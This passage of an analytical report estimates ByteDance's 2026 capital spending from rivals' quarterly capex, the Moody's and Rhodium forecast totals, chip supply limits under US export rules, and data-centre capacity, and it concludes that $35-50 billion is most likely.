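If those people supplied the $70 billion figure themselves, the proposal had survived for nearly six months and they now considered it a plan. But a property and business news site compiled the article from public information, so a writer may have added the figure from May. The article also gives no year for the spending, and since the goal is set for 2029, Zhang could have been describing a programme that runs beyond 2026. The article is the best candidate for fresh sourcing since May, but a weak one.

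### Rivals have overtaken the smaller budget

In May, a budget of 200 billion yuan made ByteDance look far ahead of its Chinese rivals, since it roughly matched the latest annual spending of Alibaba and Tencent combined. Both companies have been spending much faster since then. Caixin Global reports that capital expenditure in the quarter that ended in June was 67.7 billion yuan at Alibaba, 52.8 billion at Tencent and 11.4 billion at Baidu.

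Spread evenly, 200 billion yuan is 50 billion a quarter. At that rate, ByteDance would have spent less than Alibaba and slightly less than Tencent.

Yet Everlyn and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who added up the three companies' spending for the same quarter, called ByteDance the largest spender. If that was true of the quarter itself, ByteDance must have spent more than Alibaba's 67.7 billion yuan. Even if ByteDance spent only 50 billion yuan in the first quarter, matching Alibaba's pace for the rest of the year would bring its total to about 253 billion yuan, or $37 billion.

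This is the best reason to think that $30 billion is too low, but it has two weaknesses. SemiAnalysis may have ranked ByteDance first because of Bloomberg's report, which would make the argument circular. A single quarter can also be unusual, because a company that pays for a year's equipment at once will seem to be spending much faster than it is. Tencent paid out about 59.3 billion yuan for capital expenditure in the second quarter, of which roughly 51.4 billion was advance payment for computing power, according to a NextFin News article on the Chinese web portal NetEase.

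Still, Feng's sources said "more than" 200 billion, and every large rival was spending faster than a year earlier. ByteDance would need an unusual reason to hold back, and neither its profits nor its access to credit gives it one.

### What the Moody's and Rhodium totals imply

Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, up from $65 billion in 2025, and $165 billion in 2027. The news coverage doesn't list the companies, but they probably include ByteDance. Asia Tech Review puts 2025 spending at about $25 billion for ByteDance, $19 billion for Alibaba and $12 billion for Tencent, which leaves about $9 billion of Moody's 2025 total for Baidu and any smaller companies. If the total excluded ByteDance, those companies would have had to spend about $34 billion.

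If it did, the table shows how much of the 2026 total would be left for everyone else.

| ByteDance's spending in 2026 | Left for the other companies | Their growth from $40 billion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $110 billion | 175% |
| $50 billion | $90 billion | 125% |
| $70 billion | $70 billion | 75% |

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would spend a combined $78 billion or so in a full year at their second-quarter pace. Allowing perhaps $10 billion for smaller companies leaves a little over $50 billion for ByteDance, which is between the two May figures. This estimate is very sensitive to the three rivals' spending, and would drop to about $36 billion if they spent 20% more than their second-quarter pace.

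The bigger problem is that Moody's analysts had read Bloomberg's story. If they included $70 billion for ByteDance in their total, or slightly less, then subtracting the other companies' spending only gives back the figure they assumed.

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, published a very similar total in September. It expects AI infrastructure spending by 13 listed Chinese companies to rise 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). Stan doesn't name the companies, but ByteDance shouldn't be among them because it isn't listed.

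On that reading, Rhodium's total excludes ByteDance's own spending. But the other ten companies would have to be large. At their second-quarter pace, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would spend 528 billion yuan in a year, leaving 404 billion of the 932 billion total for the other ten. That is about 40 billion each, close to Baidu's roughly 46 billion. The ten may include state telephone companies or data-centre landlords. If they include landlords, some of the 932 billion is for buildings that ByteDance will rent.

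The $139 billion and $140 billion totals nearly match, but we can't infer much about ByteDance from either without the lists of companies they cover. The 2025 figures behind them are also close, since Rhodium's growth rate implies about 459 billion yuan for 2025, or roughly $65 billion at that year's exchange rate. If Moody's counted ByteDance and Rhodium didn't, the match is a coincidence. If they covered the same companies, either Moody's left ByteDance out or Rhodium used "listed" loosely.

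Older forecasts are even less useful because actual spending has overtaken them. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate from late 2025 that China's leading internet companies would together invest more than $70 billion in AI in 2026. Blackwood's *Data center build-out in China* forecasts spending of $84 billion by 2027 for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. If the other three kept spending at their second-quarter pace, only $6 billion of that total would be left for ByteDance.

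### Could ByteDance buy enough chips?

ByteDance intended to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026, up from about 85 billion in 2025, if it could buy the H200, according to a South China Morning Post report that de Sa-Mota (2026) summarised in *AI Daily*. That would be about half of the 200 billion yuan budget. Beijing had not approved H200 imports by early May, and until it did, ByteDance had to spend the money on other chips, use it abroad or leave it unspent.

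Chinese companies could instead rent Nvidia's best chips in other countries' data centres. But in November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such remote access, which mostly affected sites in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes the early damage. The Chinese start-up Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and its rival Moonshot AI warned that the gap between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

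The rule came too late to change most of ByteDance's spending in 2026. It could even raise capital expenditure later, because a company that loses rented chips abroad may have to buy its own at home. ByteDance could therefore have higher capital expenditure but less computing power.

Chinese chips are the main substitute, but factories can't make enough of them. ByteDance plans to buy more chips of its own design and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese suppliers. Huawei is also Tencent's largest domestic supplier, so ByteDance and Tencent are competing for some of the same chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had trouble expanding. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after the November rule and steered those designers towards much older manufacturing processes.

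Scarcity can raise prices, so it doesn't necessarily limit spending in dollars. But it makes doubling purchases within a few months much harder for ByteDance, particularly while Alibaba and Tencent are trying to do the same.

The Qualcomm deal doesn't solve the problem for 2026 either. In May, Aesop Academy (2026), a minor website, described a deal for millions of chips as "in the works", while Simonetta treated it as an agreement. At an illustrative $5,000 each, two million chips would cost $10 billion, a significant share of either budget. But Qualcomm was still developing the chips in the spring, and new designs rarely ship in the millions by the end of the same year. ByteDance might pay a deposit in 2026 and most of the bill later.

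Deposits are also the easiest way for ByteDance to reach the higher figure. If it paid in advance, as Tencent did, it could spend tens of billions of dollars in 2026 on equipment that arrives in 2027, and a cash-based capex figure would count that money in 2026. With a new loan and a shortage of chips, ByteDance would have the means and a good reason to reserve supply early.

The December report on 2027 budgets weakens that possibility a little. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their planned Nvidia spending to Chinese suppliers but hadn't decided how much because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Companies that don't yet know what they can buy are less likely to have paid for all of it. ByteDance did not respond to Reuters' questions.

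Three of Reuters' sources also expected AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Tencent's total spending may fall in 2027, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. ByteDance had discussed spending $100 billion in 2027 if business stayed favourable. The statements about Tencent and Alibaba make that look less likely than it did in May, although neither is about ByteDance itself.

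### Why data-centre capacity doesn't settle it

SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's operating data-centre capacity, or close to 5 gigawatts. The estimate is based on SemiAnalysis's study of sites and leases, not on reported budgets, and it shows that ByteDance can run equipment on the scale that either budget requires.

ByteDance's data center capacity doesn't show how much it spent in 2026, because capacity builds up over many years and capex covers only one. Landlords also paid for most of the buildings. A gigawatt of ordinary servers for storing and sending video costs far less than a gigawatt of AI servers, and nobody outside the company knows how much of each it has.

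Growth in capacity is a better guide than the total. According to International Energy Agency figures cited by Moody's, China had 28 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and is forecast to have 67 gigawatts by 2030. That is growth of about 19% a year, which would add roughly 5.3 gigawatts in 2026. If ByteDance took a fifth of the new capacity, it would gain about 1.1 gigawatts.

The next table shows how many gigawatts each budget could equip with servers if ByteDance spent all of it on equipment. The costs are assumptions, chosen to cover a wide range of hardware.

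| Equipment cost per gigawatt | Equipped with $30 billion | Equipped with $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 2.0 GW | 4.7 GW |
| $25 billion | 1.2 GW | 2.8 GW |
| $35 billion | 0.9 GW | 2.0 GW |

The $30 billion budget fits ByteDance's share of new Chinese capacity quite well, while $70 billion would need about two to four times that share. ByteDance could find more room by replacing old servers in buildings it already rents or by installing equipment abroad, so the larger figure isn't physically impossible. But it would require an exceptional year of construction and delivery, with most of the work happening after May.

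ByteDance could certainly use the equipment. Its services processed more than 30 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that AI models read and write) a day in October 2025, compared with 43 trillion at Google, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That is more than three times the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026).

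But model size is a poor measure of spending, because the computing power needed for training also depends on the amount of data and how many parameters are active at once. According to the November account of his meeting, Zhang said ByteDance's training data was several orders of magnitude smaller than its leading competitors'. A very large model trained on relatively little data may need fewer chips than its size suggests.

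BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, found that AI spending was already visible in China's trade data, but these national statistics don't show ByteDance's spending separately.

### How much could ByteDance have spent by December?

If ByteDance spent 50 billion yuan in each of the first two quarters, in line with the smaller budget, and then doubled its quarterly spending, it would finish the year at 300 billion yuan, or about $44 billion. To reach 400 billion yuan, the bottom of Bloomberg's range, it would have to spend 150 billion in each of the last two quarters. That is about 25% more than the 120.5 billion that Alibaba and Tencent together spent in the second quarter.

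A faster start would only slightly reduce the spending needed later in the year. If ByteDance had already reached 70 billion yuan in the second quarter, it would still need to spend 140 billion yuan in each of the third and fourth quarters.

A total of $35 billion to $50 billion therefore seems most likely. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that spending reaches $59 billion, the bottom of Bloomberg's range, and a one-in-four chance that it stays below $35 billion. That puts the odds at about two to one that the South China Morning Post's figure is closer than Bloomberg's. This estimate is most likely to be too low if ByteDance makes large advance payments for chips or if the total counts new leases in full.
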